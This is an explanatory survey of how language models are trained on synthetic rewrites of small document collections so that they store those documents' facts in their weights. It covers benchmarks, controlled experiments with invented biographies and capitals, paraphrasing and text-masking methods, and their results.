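# Training Language Models on Synthetic Rewrites of Documents: How It Works and What the Models Can Answer Afterwards

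## What does it mean to put a document's knowledge into a model's weights?

Knowledge injection is training that makes a language model store the facts of given documents in its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The model can then answer questions about the documents without being given them. This is useful when the model's original training text contained little or none of the material, as with a firm's internal files, patient records or a specialist archive. Simply training on the documents works badly when there are few of them. According to *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it, but a small collection may state it only once. One remedy is to have a language model rewrite the documents many times, as paraphrases, sets of questions, notes or study material,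 and to train on the rewrites. Most experiments with this method use open models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the results may not carry over to those systems.

### Tokens, weights and training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the weights determine those probabilities. Training takes an existing text of tokens x₁ to x_T and measures how badly the model predicted it, using the loss

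$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the sum, and a surprise adds a lot. The training program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of text.

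Take an invented document of three sentences:

> Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics. Tarnholm Optics makes lenses for lighthouses. Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in Velmouth.

After the words "Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in", an untrained model might give "Velmouth" a probability of 0.001. If the name is one token and we use natural logarithms, it adds 6.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the name adds only 0.1. The fact is now "in the weights" in the sense that they give the right name a high probability after these words. No single weight contains the town's name, and in practice researchers find out whether a model has a fact by asking it. The loss measures only how well the model predicts this sentence in this wording, not whether it can say where Hedda Quill's company is.

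Pretraining applies next-token prediction to a general collection of text, about 15 trillion tokens for the open models that Yang and colleagues discussed in 2024. Continued pretraining trains the finished model in the same way on new text, and is the usual stage for knowledge injection. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests with good responses, so that it answers a request instead of merely continuing the text. A model without this training is called a base model. Any of these stages can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources and leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, U and V, and the model computes with W + UV. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

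### Weights, prompt or search

A model can also answer correctly about Velmouth without training if the user pastes the document into the prompt. The fact is available only while the text stays there, and the model has to process the whole document again for each new conversation. This is a burden when documents are long. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports an average of about 117,000 tokens for the company filings behind one popular set of financial questions.

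Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts only the relevant passages in the prompt. In the usual procedure, described by Tang and Yang (2024) in *MultiHop-RAG*, the system cuts the documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its content. When a question comes in, the system fetches the K chunks whose vectors match it best, and the language model answers from the question and those chunks. Such a system is easy to update because a changed document needs only new entries in the index, but the answer depends on the search finding the right passage. With continued pretraining, the model must instead have encoded all the supporting knowledge before the question arrives, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) points out.

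Some methods fall between giving the model a document's text and training the model on it. They keep a compressed key-value cache, which stores the model's internal results from reading the document, and load it in place of the text. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) compares these methods with training.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, give two reasons to put knowledge in the weights instead of retrieving passages with a search. The first is that RAG has practical drawbacks, including slower answers, longer prompts and a more complicated system. They also suggest that a model may relate facts to one another more readily when it holds them all in its weights. This second reason needs testing, and retrieval remains a strong alternative.

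Knowledge injection also differs from knowledge editing, as Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPA*. Editing changes isolated facts in a trained model, while injection requires the model to learn a whole corpus of interrelated facts in many wordings.

### From source corpus to closed-book test

The studies share one basic procedure. A language model, called the generator, receives a document from the source corpus *D* with an instruction such as "rephrase this" or "write questions and answers about this", and produces new text. The collected output is the synthetic corpus *A*(*D*), where *A* is the augmentation method. Researchers then continue pretraining the target model on *A*(*D*) and test it closed-book, with no part of *D* in the prompt. An open-book test includes the documents, or retrieved parts of them, in the prompt.

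From the invented document, a generator might write "Velmouth is home to Tarnholm Optics, the lighthouse-lens maker that Hedda Quill founded", or the question and answer "Where does Tarnholm Optics have its headquarters? In Velmouth." Both restate facts from the document. The generator has the source text in its prompt while it writes. Yang and colleagues chose this setup to reduce invented facts, but it doesn't rule them out.

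To train Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo expand 1.3 million tokens of original text into 455 million, about 350 times as much. Earlier projects that adapted models to fields such as medicine or law had at least 10,000 times more original text. The model that writes the text doesn't have to be stronger than the one being trained. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write its own training text.

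Replay data and explicit naming both affect the results. Replay data is general text that researchers usually mix in to help the model keep its earlier abilities. It made up a tenth of the mix in the main experiments of Lin and colleagues and in those of Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. Closed-book questions and training text both have to identify their subjects, because a question like "Where was he born?" can't be answered without the passage it refers to. In preliminary runs, Han and colleagues got lower accuracy when they left out labels such as the title of a story or the name of a company. A rewrite that reads "the company has its headquarters in Velmouth" does little to teach the model where a particular company is based, because it doesn't identify the company.

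### The test sets

Six sets of documents and questions recur in this research. Most were built as reading tests with the text supplied, but in knowledge-injection studies the model must answer without it.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains four-choice questions on English stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens each, most of them science fiction from Project Gutenberg. The question writers read the whole text. People with unlimited time answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, but on half of the questions, most annotators who had only 45 seconds chose a wrong answer. Knowledge-injection studies generally use the 265 of the 381 articles that have public answers, which total about 1.3 million tokens and come with 4,609 questions. The score is the share of correct choices, and random guessing gives 25%.

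Yang and colleagues made the questions answerable closed-book by adding the article's title and author to each question. They also checked that the texts were obscure enough to be worth teaching. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the article and 86.1% with it. Small differences between papers' scores mean little because test procedures vary. Yang and colleagues show the model five worked examples and have it reason before it chooses, while Han and colleagues give no examples, ask for a short explanation and average over eight responses. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) uses only the 115 articles of the validation split.

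**The SQuAD subset.** For *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of text from the passage. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) used 200 of the passages for knowledge injection, on the grounds that the base model fully understands them when they are in the prompt but cannot reliably answer the questions without them. Tang and colleagues test on 974 questions about 200 such passages. The answers are free text, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each one conveys the reference answer. They give the judge only the first paragraph of each answer, because base models often answer correctly and then go on to generate more questions, which had caused the judge to mark correct answers wrong.

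SimpleWikiQA is a subset of SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer and were selected to be hard for GPT-4. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions according to *HalluLens* (2025). Lin and colleagues kept the 3,449 questions that have a Wikipedia page among their references, and they grade answers with GPT-4o. Because the facts come from Wikipedia, any mainstream model was already trained on them in pretraining. SimpleWikiQA therefore tests whether further training can improve a model's recall of obscure facts, which may be easier than teaching it new ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found noisy and incorrect labels in SimpleQA, so even a model with perfect recall would probably score below 100%.

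*FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues) contains 10,231 questions about 361 public filings of 40 American companies. Of the 8,908 questions that the paper sorts by type, 28% need only information in the filing and 66% need a calculation or a comparison of numbers. A model could therefore store every figure in the filings and still get answers wrong because of arithmetic mistakes.

FinanceBench scores from different papers are not directly comparable, because studies use different parts of the benchmark and different models as judges. According to Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* page, 150 questions are free for noncommercial use and the full set requires a licence. Questions built from templates around standard financial metrics make up 78% of the full set but only a third of the free sample. Han and colleagues test on 150 questions, with Qwen3-14B as judge. Lin and colleagues describe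 the full set, grade with GPT-4o and report the information-extraction questions separately.

**LongHealth** consists of 20 invented patient cases of 5,090 to 6,754 words each, with 400 multiple-choice questions (*Medmarks*, 2026). The questions test whether a model can extract information, recognise what is absent from a record, and put events in order. Because the patients are invented, a model cannot have learned their histories elsewhere unless the test files were in its pretraining text. Han and colleagues score LongHealth by accuracy, as they do QuALITY.

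For **MultiHop-RAG**, Tang and Yang collected 609 news articles from late 2023, averaging about 2,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 write 2,556 questions. Most require evidence from two to four articles. The other 12% have no answer in the collection, and the correct response is to say so. Tang and colleagues use the questions closed-book, without worked examples, and grade only the first sentence of the output, so that a long reply can't get credit for containing the right answer by chance.

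Scores on these sets start from very different levels. The table gives closed-book results for target models before any training on the documents.

| Test set | Model | Score before training | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| SQuAD subset | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | Tang and colleagues |
| SimpleWikiQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | Lin and colleagues |
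| FinanceBench, all questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | Lin and colleagues |
| MultiHop-RAG | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | Tang and colleagues |
| MultiHop-RAG | Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | Tang and colleagues |

Scores on MultiHop-RAG are probably high because many of the answers are easy to guess. More than half of the questions are about comparisons or timing, and their answers are mostly "yes", "no", "before" or "after". Many of the rest describe a well-known company or person in enough detail that a model can guess the name from general knowledge. A score of 85% on MultiHop-RAG may therefore reflect less learning from the documents than a score of 60% on SimpleWikiQA.

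## Why can a model recite a document and still fail a question about it?

After training on the invented document about Hedda Quill, a model may complete "Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in" with "Velmouth" every time and still name the wrong town when a user asks where the company is based. This can happen because the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the document's own wording, and a question puts different words before the answer.

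A model has stored a fact if at least one prompt produces the right answer, but whether it can retrieve the fact also depends on the wording or format of the request. A closed-book test usually asks for a fact in only one way, so a wrong answer may mean either that the weights don't contain the fact or that the request didn't retrieve it.

### One hundred thousand invented people

This is hard to study in a model trained on the internet. If such a model correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned this from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question with its answer. To rule out the second possibility, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work.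 In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography, with one sentence for each of these six attributes, in that order. A program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. The full name appears only in the first sentence, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", and the other sentences use pronouns.

The main model had the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights. It trained on all the biographies until it predicted the attributes in them almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about 50,000 of the people, half the total. There were six questions per person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then tested it on the same six questions about the other half, whose biographies it had read but about whom it had never seen a question. Its wrong answers can't be due to the form of the questions,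 which it had already seen in fine-tuning.

The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which come straight after the name, and poor for the other attributes. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since always answering "New York" would get 13.7% of the work cities right. More training didn't help. A model with 682 million weights also failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies, whatever the fine-tuning settings.

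Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the biographies, giving each person several entries with new sentence templates, a new order, or both. The table shows the accuracy on people whose questions the model had not seen.

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, standard order | 41% |
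| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

In this data, changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the words. Random order didn't help when a person had only one biography, so the gain came from giving the model several arrangements of the same person's facts. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped, as did adding French translations, which brought accuracy to about 40%.

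### Where the model keeps an attribute

The order of the sentences matters because of what the model can use as a clue. In the standard order, the employer comes after four other attributes, so training on the biography teaches the model

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

whereas a question about the employer requires

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$$

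There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 possible birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people. The date and city together therefore almost always identify the person, and the model can predict the employer without using the name. For example, it can learn that whoever was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works for Meta. A question that supplies only the name then lacks the information the model learned to use. Shuffling the sentences removes this shortcut because the employer's sentence sometimes comes first, when the model has only the name to predict from.

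Allen-Zhu and Li checked this account with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's internal activations while the model stays frozen or nearly so. They fed biographies to the trained models and applied probes at six points, each just before one of the attributes. In the model trained on one biography per person in the standard order, the employer probe's accuracy was no better than about 2%, close to guessing, until the word right before the employer, where it jumped to more than 99%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was already almost perfect at the first point, after the name and before any attribute.

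Another set of probes read the activations after an input containing only a person's full name. Across versions of the data, the accuracy of these probes closely followed the accuracy on questions. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on questions works when the model has tied an attribute to the name and fails when it has tied it to the surrounding text. But the evidence is a correlation, and a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

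Some links between attributes are hard to remove. Models did worst on questions about the city where a person works, probably because the employer determines the city and the model learns to link it to the company instead of the person. In another version of the data, the researchers shuffled three pairs of sentences but kept the order within each pair fixed, such as university before major. Probes could then predict the second attribute of a pair much better after the model had read the first, even when each person had more than one biography. A rewrite that changes every word of a document but keeps its facts in the same order could leave similar links in place.

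### When only some people have several biographies

In real text, some people appear in hundreds of articles and others in only one. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people they called celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to an original group of 100,000 people who had one biography each, with its sentences in random order. They trained a model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on the original group. Adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about the original group had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that the model now tied the original group's attributes more directly to their names. It seems to have learned from the celebrities how to store a biography, and applied this to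 people it had read about only once.

A pretrained model might not store a new document properly at the first attempt, even though it has read a great deal about well-documented people and things. The limits of the celebrity effect suggest why. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books, the model still struggled with the other biographies. The benefit also shrank when the two groups' biographies differed slightly in format, for example when only one group's repeated the full name in each sentence. A firm's internal files may look even less like anything the model has read in many versions. Still, the effect suggests that rewriting some documents in a collection could help with the rest, provided they are alike in form.

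Based on these results, Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a language model rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, because fine-tuning afterwards is often too late. They considered a rewriting model with 7 billion weights, or even fewer, good enough, since it only has to rearrange facts in the text it is given. They also advised adding questions and answers to pretraining. When they mixed in questions about half of the people from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one biography per person.

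The idea of rewriting a small set of documents before training on it comes largely from this study. Others had already seen that varied versions of the training text could help, but this study used biographies to demonstrate the effect under controlled conditions and explain it. Tang and colleagues cite it to argue that training directly on sparse documents fits the model to the documents' wording. The evidence comes from very small models trained on almost nothing except formulaic biographies. The biography researchers say that follow-up work found similar results with a billion-weight model and biographies of 20 million people, and that another team confirmed them in the pretrained Llama-7B.

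### Five request forms or one

With single biographies, the model failed to answer questions because it had not associated the facts with the right name. A model can also associate a fact with the right subject and still produce it in response to only one kind of request. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolated this case in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* by teaching models how people ask for facts before teaching them the facts.

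Most of their experiments use Pythia-410M, an open pretrained model with 410 million weights, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model trains on 1,000 of the pairs in five forms:

- a statement, "The capital of A is B."
- a label, "Capital of A: B."
- a question with its answer
- an exchange between a user and an assistant
- an instruction, "Name the capital of A: B."

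A second copy trains on the same pairs written only as statements, with the same total amount of text. In the second stage, both copies train identically on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements. Each new fact appears about eleven times, scattered through ordinary text. Any difference in how the two copies answer questions about the new facts must therefore come from the first stage.

The researchers tested 300 of the new facts by asking for them in eight ways. The table shows the share of capitals that were correct, averaged over eight training runs.

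| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

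Both copies did equally well when tested with the training sentence. But the copy trained only on statements never produced a capital when the request was formatted as a list item, even after four times as much training on the new facts. Someone who tested this copy only with the list format would wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.

The five forms helped with some new requests much more than others. The list form that improved so much differs from a first-stage form only by a dash at the beginning. "X's capital is" and "X capital:", which share no pair of consecutive tokens with the earlier forms, improved much less. So the first stage taught the model to answer requests similar to those it had practised, but did not give it a general ability to use what it knows.

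The model learned to answer those requests largely independently of the facts in them. When the first stage used labels that matched every country with the wrong capital, the model later retrieved 63.9% of the new, correct capitals through the list form. When the first stage was about currencies, it retrieved 90.0%. Practice on a few of the new facts also carried over to the others. Jang and colleagues took a model that had seen only statements in the first stage and wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms during the second. When tested through the list form on facts it had seen only as statements, the model's accuracy rose from zero to 38.1%, and with 20% of the facts it reached 74.4%. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements gave 0.3%. For synthetic text, this suggests that more paraphrases of a sentence may do little to help a model answer a request in a quite different format,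 while a modest number of examples in that format may help it answer such requests about the whole collection.

The size of the problem varies with the model and the type of fact. Without practice on the five forms, Llama-3.2-1B answered 4.8% of the list requests and Pythia-1.4B 4.0%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3%, evidently because its pretraining had prepared it for such requests. With practice, all three reached 99.7%. Birth years were also easier to retrieve than capitals, perhaps because a year often follows a colon.

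### Changing the model's state just before the answer

The last words of the request mattered most. For the copy trained only on statements, changing "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is" raised accuracy from zero to 94.8%. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made almost no difference.

This led Jang and colleagues to look at the model's hidden state at the last token before the answer, which they call the context state. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a vector of numbers, and it predicts the next token from the vector at the final position. The researchers ran the model on a list request but replaced that vector, at an early layer, with the one from the matching statement, "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. Putting the list request's vector into the statement cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Neither a random vector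 of the same length nor a replacement at the country's name restored accuracy.

A vector from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), and so did one from a request about a currency (94.6%). Neither vector could contain the missing capital, so the model must already have had it in its weights. Part of the effect comes just from the word "is". At the fourth layer, a vector from "The weather today is" restored 73.4% of the answers, but two layers later it restored only about 2%. By then, a vector had to come from a request that named a country to have much effect.

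The researchers also produced most of the effect by adding one fixed vector to the context state. They calculated it as the difference between prompts that end in "is" and prompts that end in a colon, with the neutral word "value" in place of "capital". Adding it raised accuracy through the list form from zero to 92.1%.

These interventions come after the model has learned the facts. To see whether the context state also matters during learning, Jang and colleagues trained a model on the unchanged statements while shifting its context state towards the states that lists, labels and questions produce. They then removed the shift and tested the model normally. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to construct the shift, was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after random shifts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the corresponding figures were 99.3%, 48.2% and 72.2%.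 The conditions in which a model learns a sentence therefore affect which requests for the fact it can later answer, even if the sentence stays the same.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real documents. A statement like "The capital of X is Y" contains a single fact and names its subject, whereas the facts in a story or a financial report are spread over many pages. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that larger or instruction-tuned models may depend less on practice with particular forms of request. All four models they used have fewer than two billion weights.

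### Training on the articles themselves

Yang and colleagues tested this with real text and a larger pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. They continued its pretraining on the unmodified QuALITY articles, mixed with replay data. On questions about the articles, the resulting model scored below the 39.5% that Llama 3 8B had reached before this training. The researchers had tuned both the number of passes through the articles and the share of replay data, so a poor choice of these settings is unlikely to explain the drop. The model also did badly when asked, after instruction tuning, to summarise the articles from their titles and authors alone. When the researchers requested more detail, it made more false claims and added few of the main points.

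Yang and colleagues propose two explanations for the lower score. The articles are a narrower kind of text than the model's original training data, so heavy training on them may damage its general command of English. The articles may also state each piece of knowledge in too few ways for the model to learn it well. One example they mention is the reversal curse, in which a model trained only on statements that run from A to B fails to answer questions that run from B to A. *Continually self-improving AI* (Yang, 2026) still presents both explanations as conjectures.

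The controlled studies support the explanation about variety. The biography experiments show that a model can memorise a text almost word for word and still answer hardly any questions about it, and that training on several versions of the text can fix this. The experiments with capitals also show that some of the knowledge from the articles may be in the weights even when the model can't use it to answer a multiple-choice question.

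Lack of variety can explain why the score didn't rise, but not why it fell. A model that learned nothing from the articles and lost no abilities should still have scored about 39.5%. Training therefore probably damaged some general abilities, especially since the test requires the model to follow worked examples and reason before it chooses an answer. Neither controlled study tests this. The models that read only biographies had no general abilities to lose, and the experiments with capitals measure recall of the invented facts. Putting the articles in the prompt would help check this. If the model trained on them then did worse than the original Llama 3 8B, missing knowledge could not be the reason.

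## How far do paraphrases get, and where do they stop helping?

The simplest way to give a model several versions of a document is to have a generator paraphrase it. In most tests, training on paraphrases works much better than repeating the original text. But the gain depends heavily on the documents and the questions, and for long stories, more paraphrases soon add little.

### Making the paraphrases

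Researchers usually write a few fixed prompts and run each one many times. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) prompted a generator to rewrite web text in four styles: words a toddler could understand, English like Wikipedia's, terse and abstruse language, and questions and answers. Yang and colleagues based their easy, medium and hard prompts for the QuALITY articles on the first three.

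One prompt can yield many versions because the generator picks its words partly at random. It gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ and chooses that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where T is a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the highest-scoring token almost always wins and every run gives nearly the same text. At 1.0, the value Yang and colleagues used, the generator follows its own unaltered probabilities, and the runs soon diverge.

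Long texts are harder to paraphrase. Maini and colleagues found that a generator often lost information when they gave it more than 300 tokens to rephrase, so they kept to that limit. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a very large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a method for longer documents. The generator rewrites a document chunk by chunk with the surrounding text as context, and a program joins the pieces. A check then compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source.

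An easy paraphrase of the invented document about Hedda Quill might read:

> Hedda Quill started a company called Tarnholm Optics. The company makes lenses for lighthouses. Its main office is in Velmouth.

And a hard one:

> Tarnholm Optics, a manufacturer of lighthouse lenses established by Hedda Quill, maintains its headquarters in Velmouth.

The two versions differ in vocabulary and sentence length. The hard version also puts the company before its founder, so the model gets practice in predicting "Hedda Quill" after "Tarnholm Optics". But the town comes last in both, as in the original, so neither gives practice in naming the company based in Velmouth. Both also contain only statements, and in the experiments with capitals, training on statements did little to prepare a model for requests in other formats. Running the same prompts another thousand times would probably change little besides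 the wording.

### Early results

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested training on paraphrases of news that the models could not have seen. The news came from Wikipedia text about events in the United States from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-choice questions about the text and ten paraphrases of each chunk, using a different random seed for each paraphrase. The table shows the share of correct answers from three models with 7 billion weights.

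| Model | Before training | Trained on the original text | Trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Llama 2's accuracy fell when it trained on the original text, as Llama 3 8B's later did on the QuALITY articles. With paraphrases, Llama 2's accuracy rose slightly instead. For all three models, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that a model learns new knowledge only if the training text repeats it in many different ways. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, because ten paraphrases also make each pass about ten times as long.

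Maini and colleagues used paraphrases for a different purpose, pretraining models from scratch. Mixing rephrased web pages with the originals made pretraining about three times faster for models with up to 1.3 billion weights. They also concluded that synthetic data can't impart new knowledge. Paraphrases can still help with knowledge injection, because the source documents already contain the facts and the paraphrases only have to make them easier to learn.

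### Long stories, Wikipedia pages and short passages

Yang and colleagues used paraphrases as a baseline for EntiGraph, their method of generating text about how the entities in a document relate to one another. They trained Llama 3 8B on increasing amounts of paraphrased QuALITY articles, up to 38 million tokens, about 29 times the length of the originals. At that point the model was clearly less accurate than one trained on EntiGraph text, and its accuracy was rising more slowly. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of text, the model trained on paraphrases also made more false claims when it summarised the articles from memory. Because the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens, nobody knows how the model would have scored with 455 million tokens of paraphrases, the amount of text they generated with EntiGraph.

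Lin and colleagues used far more paraphrases, about 4 billion words for each set of documents. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 25.7% of the questions in SimpleWikiQA after training on paraphrases, compared with 15.9% after training repeatedly on the original pages. Accuracy levelled off early, which they attribute to the limited number of ways a model can paraphrase a document.

The paraphrases contained most of the answers. Lin and colleagues had a larger model judge whether the generated texts contained enough information to answer 100 of the questions. After about 75 texts per document, most of these questions were answerable, and the rewriting methods differed little. The model must therefore have been trained on many facts that it later failed to produce.

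Too little variety in wording may be part of the reason paraphrases stop helping, as Lin and colleagues suspect, but it can't be the whole explanation. They measured variety with self-BLEU, a score for how many word sequences the texts generated from one document share. The paraphrases were very similar to one another by this measure, but so was the synthetic QA, which worked much better on SimpleWikiQA. On the SQuAD passages, Tang and colleagues found that paraphrases were more varied than synthetic QA but led to a slightly lower score.

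Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase those 200 SQuAD passages until it had produced 120 million tokens, then trained the same model on the paraphrases. Its accuracy rose from 31.3% to 86.9%, close to the 91.4% it reached with the passage in the prompt.

The type of answer is probably one reason short passages benefit so much more than long stories. A SQuAD answer is copied from the passage, so almost any faithful paraphrase repeats it near the words that identify it. The answer to a QuALITY question, such as what an author thinks about something, may not appear in any single sentence. Lin and colleagues' FinanceBench results support this explanation because they compare different questions about the same documents. Training on paraphrases of the filings instead of repeated copies raised accuracy from 18.4% to 43.9% on questions that only require finding information, but from 10.5%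 to 17.6% on the full set, which includes many calculations.

The documents also differ in length. A generator can restate everything in a short paragraph, but it may drop details from a 5,000-token story. Paraphrases helped much less on SimpleWikiQA, even though its questions also have short answers. Its sources are whole Wikipedia pages, and its questions are deliberately hard.

Two other differences may make the contrast look larger than it is. Tang and colleagues generated about 4,000 tokens for every token of the SQuAD passages, compared with the 29 for QuALITY. QuALITY also leaves less room for improvement, since Llama 3 8B scored only 60.4% even when a search supplied text from the articles. Tang and colleagues did not test paraphrases on QuALITY because Yang and colleagues had already found them weaker than EntiGraph. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the documents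 themselves without a test that uses the same amount of rewriting per source token for both sets.

### One rewrite read ten times, or ten rewrites read once

*Kimi K2* reports a comparison on a much larger scale. The finished model has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Its developers trained an early version on Wikipedia-style text in three ways, each covering the content ten times, and then tested it on SimpleQA.

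| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions | 1 | 28.9% |

Rephrasing beat repetition here too, which suggests that the advantage isn't confined to small models. But the gain is modest, and most of it came from the first rewrite. A model that reads one rewritten version ten times sees the same text in every pass, so variety between passes can't explain that part of the gain. The rewrite may have stated the facts more clearly, and it may also have given the model a second wording of pages it had already read in pretraining. Going from one version to ten added only 1.5 points, which could partly be chance on a test of about 4,300 questions. The developers went on to rephrase other large collections, each at most twice.

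### Damaging the text instead of rewriting it

If repetition fails because the model sees exactly the same text every time, small random changes might help without any paraphrasing. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, tested this idea at IBM. Their program damages the text that the model reads, in a different way on each pass, but leaves the tokens that the model has to predict unchanged. If x̃ is a damaged copy of the text x, the loss becomes

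$$L_{\text{CAT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_{t-1})$$

where 𝔼 denotes the average over random damaged copies. This equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$L_{\text{CAT}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t}) \right]$$

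Here x<ₜ means all the tokens before position t. The penalty measures how much worse the predictions become when the preceding text is damaged. It is large for a model that relies on one accidental clue, because the prediction fails whenever that clue is missing.

Pulivarthi and colleagues tried four kinds of damage. Three select each token with a fixed probability, and probabilities between 0.15 and 0.30 worked best. The fourth, MASKER, selects keywords. The table shows each scheme applied to the words before "Velmouth" in the invented document, with □ for a masked token. The last column gives Mistral-7B's results on Companies, a dataset with descriptions of 24 invented firms and 689 test questions.

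| Scheme | Replacement | What the model might read before "Velmouth" | Correct on Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in | 13.6% |
| Mask | A mask token | Tarnholm □ has its headquarters □ | 26.8% |
| Rand | Random tokens from the vocabulary | Tarnholm Optics river its headquarters purple | 26.4% |
| SSMBA | Plausible words proposed by a second model | Tarnholm Optics has its offices in | 21.2% |
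| MASKER | A mask token in place of keywords | □ □ has its headquarters in | 17.7% |

Before training, the model answered 6.8% of the questions. The two crudest schemes did best. MASKER may do worse because keywords are often names, and a question about a company usually includes only its name.

The KItCAT researchers also compared masking with rewriting. Masking the original text gave 26.8%. Ordinary training gave 22.4% on nine times as much data made with paraphrases, and 24.5% on five times as much made with EntiGraph. They conclude that masking is equivalent to having five to nine times as much data. But with ten times the data, their results were 27.4% for paraphrases and 36.1% for EntiGraph, so rewriting catches up with masking or overtakes it.

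The multiples are also misleading, because the tenfold paraphrase set contains 397,000 tokens, less than five times the 85,000 of the original, while the tenfold EntiGraph set contains 833,000. The average paraphrase was therefore less than half as long as its source and may have left out facts. But masking reached a score similar to that of the tenfold paraphrases with about 15% of the computation.

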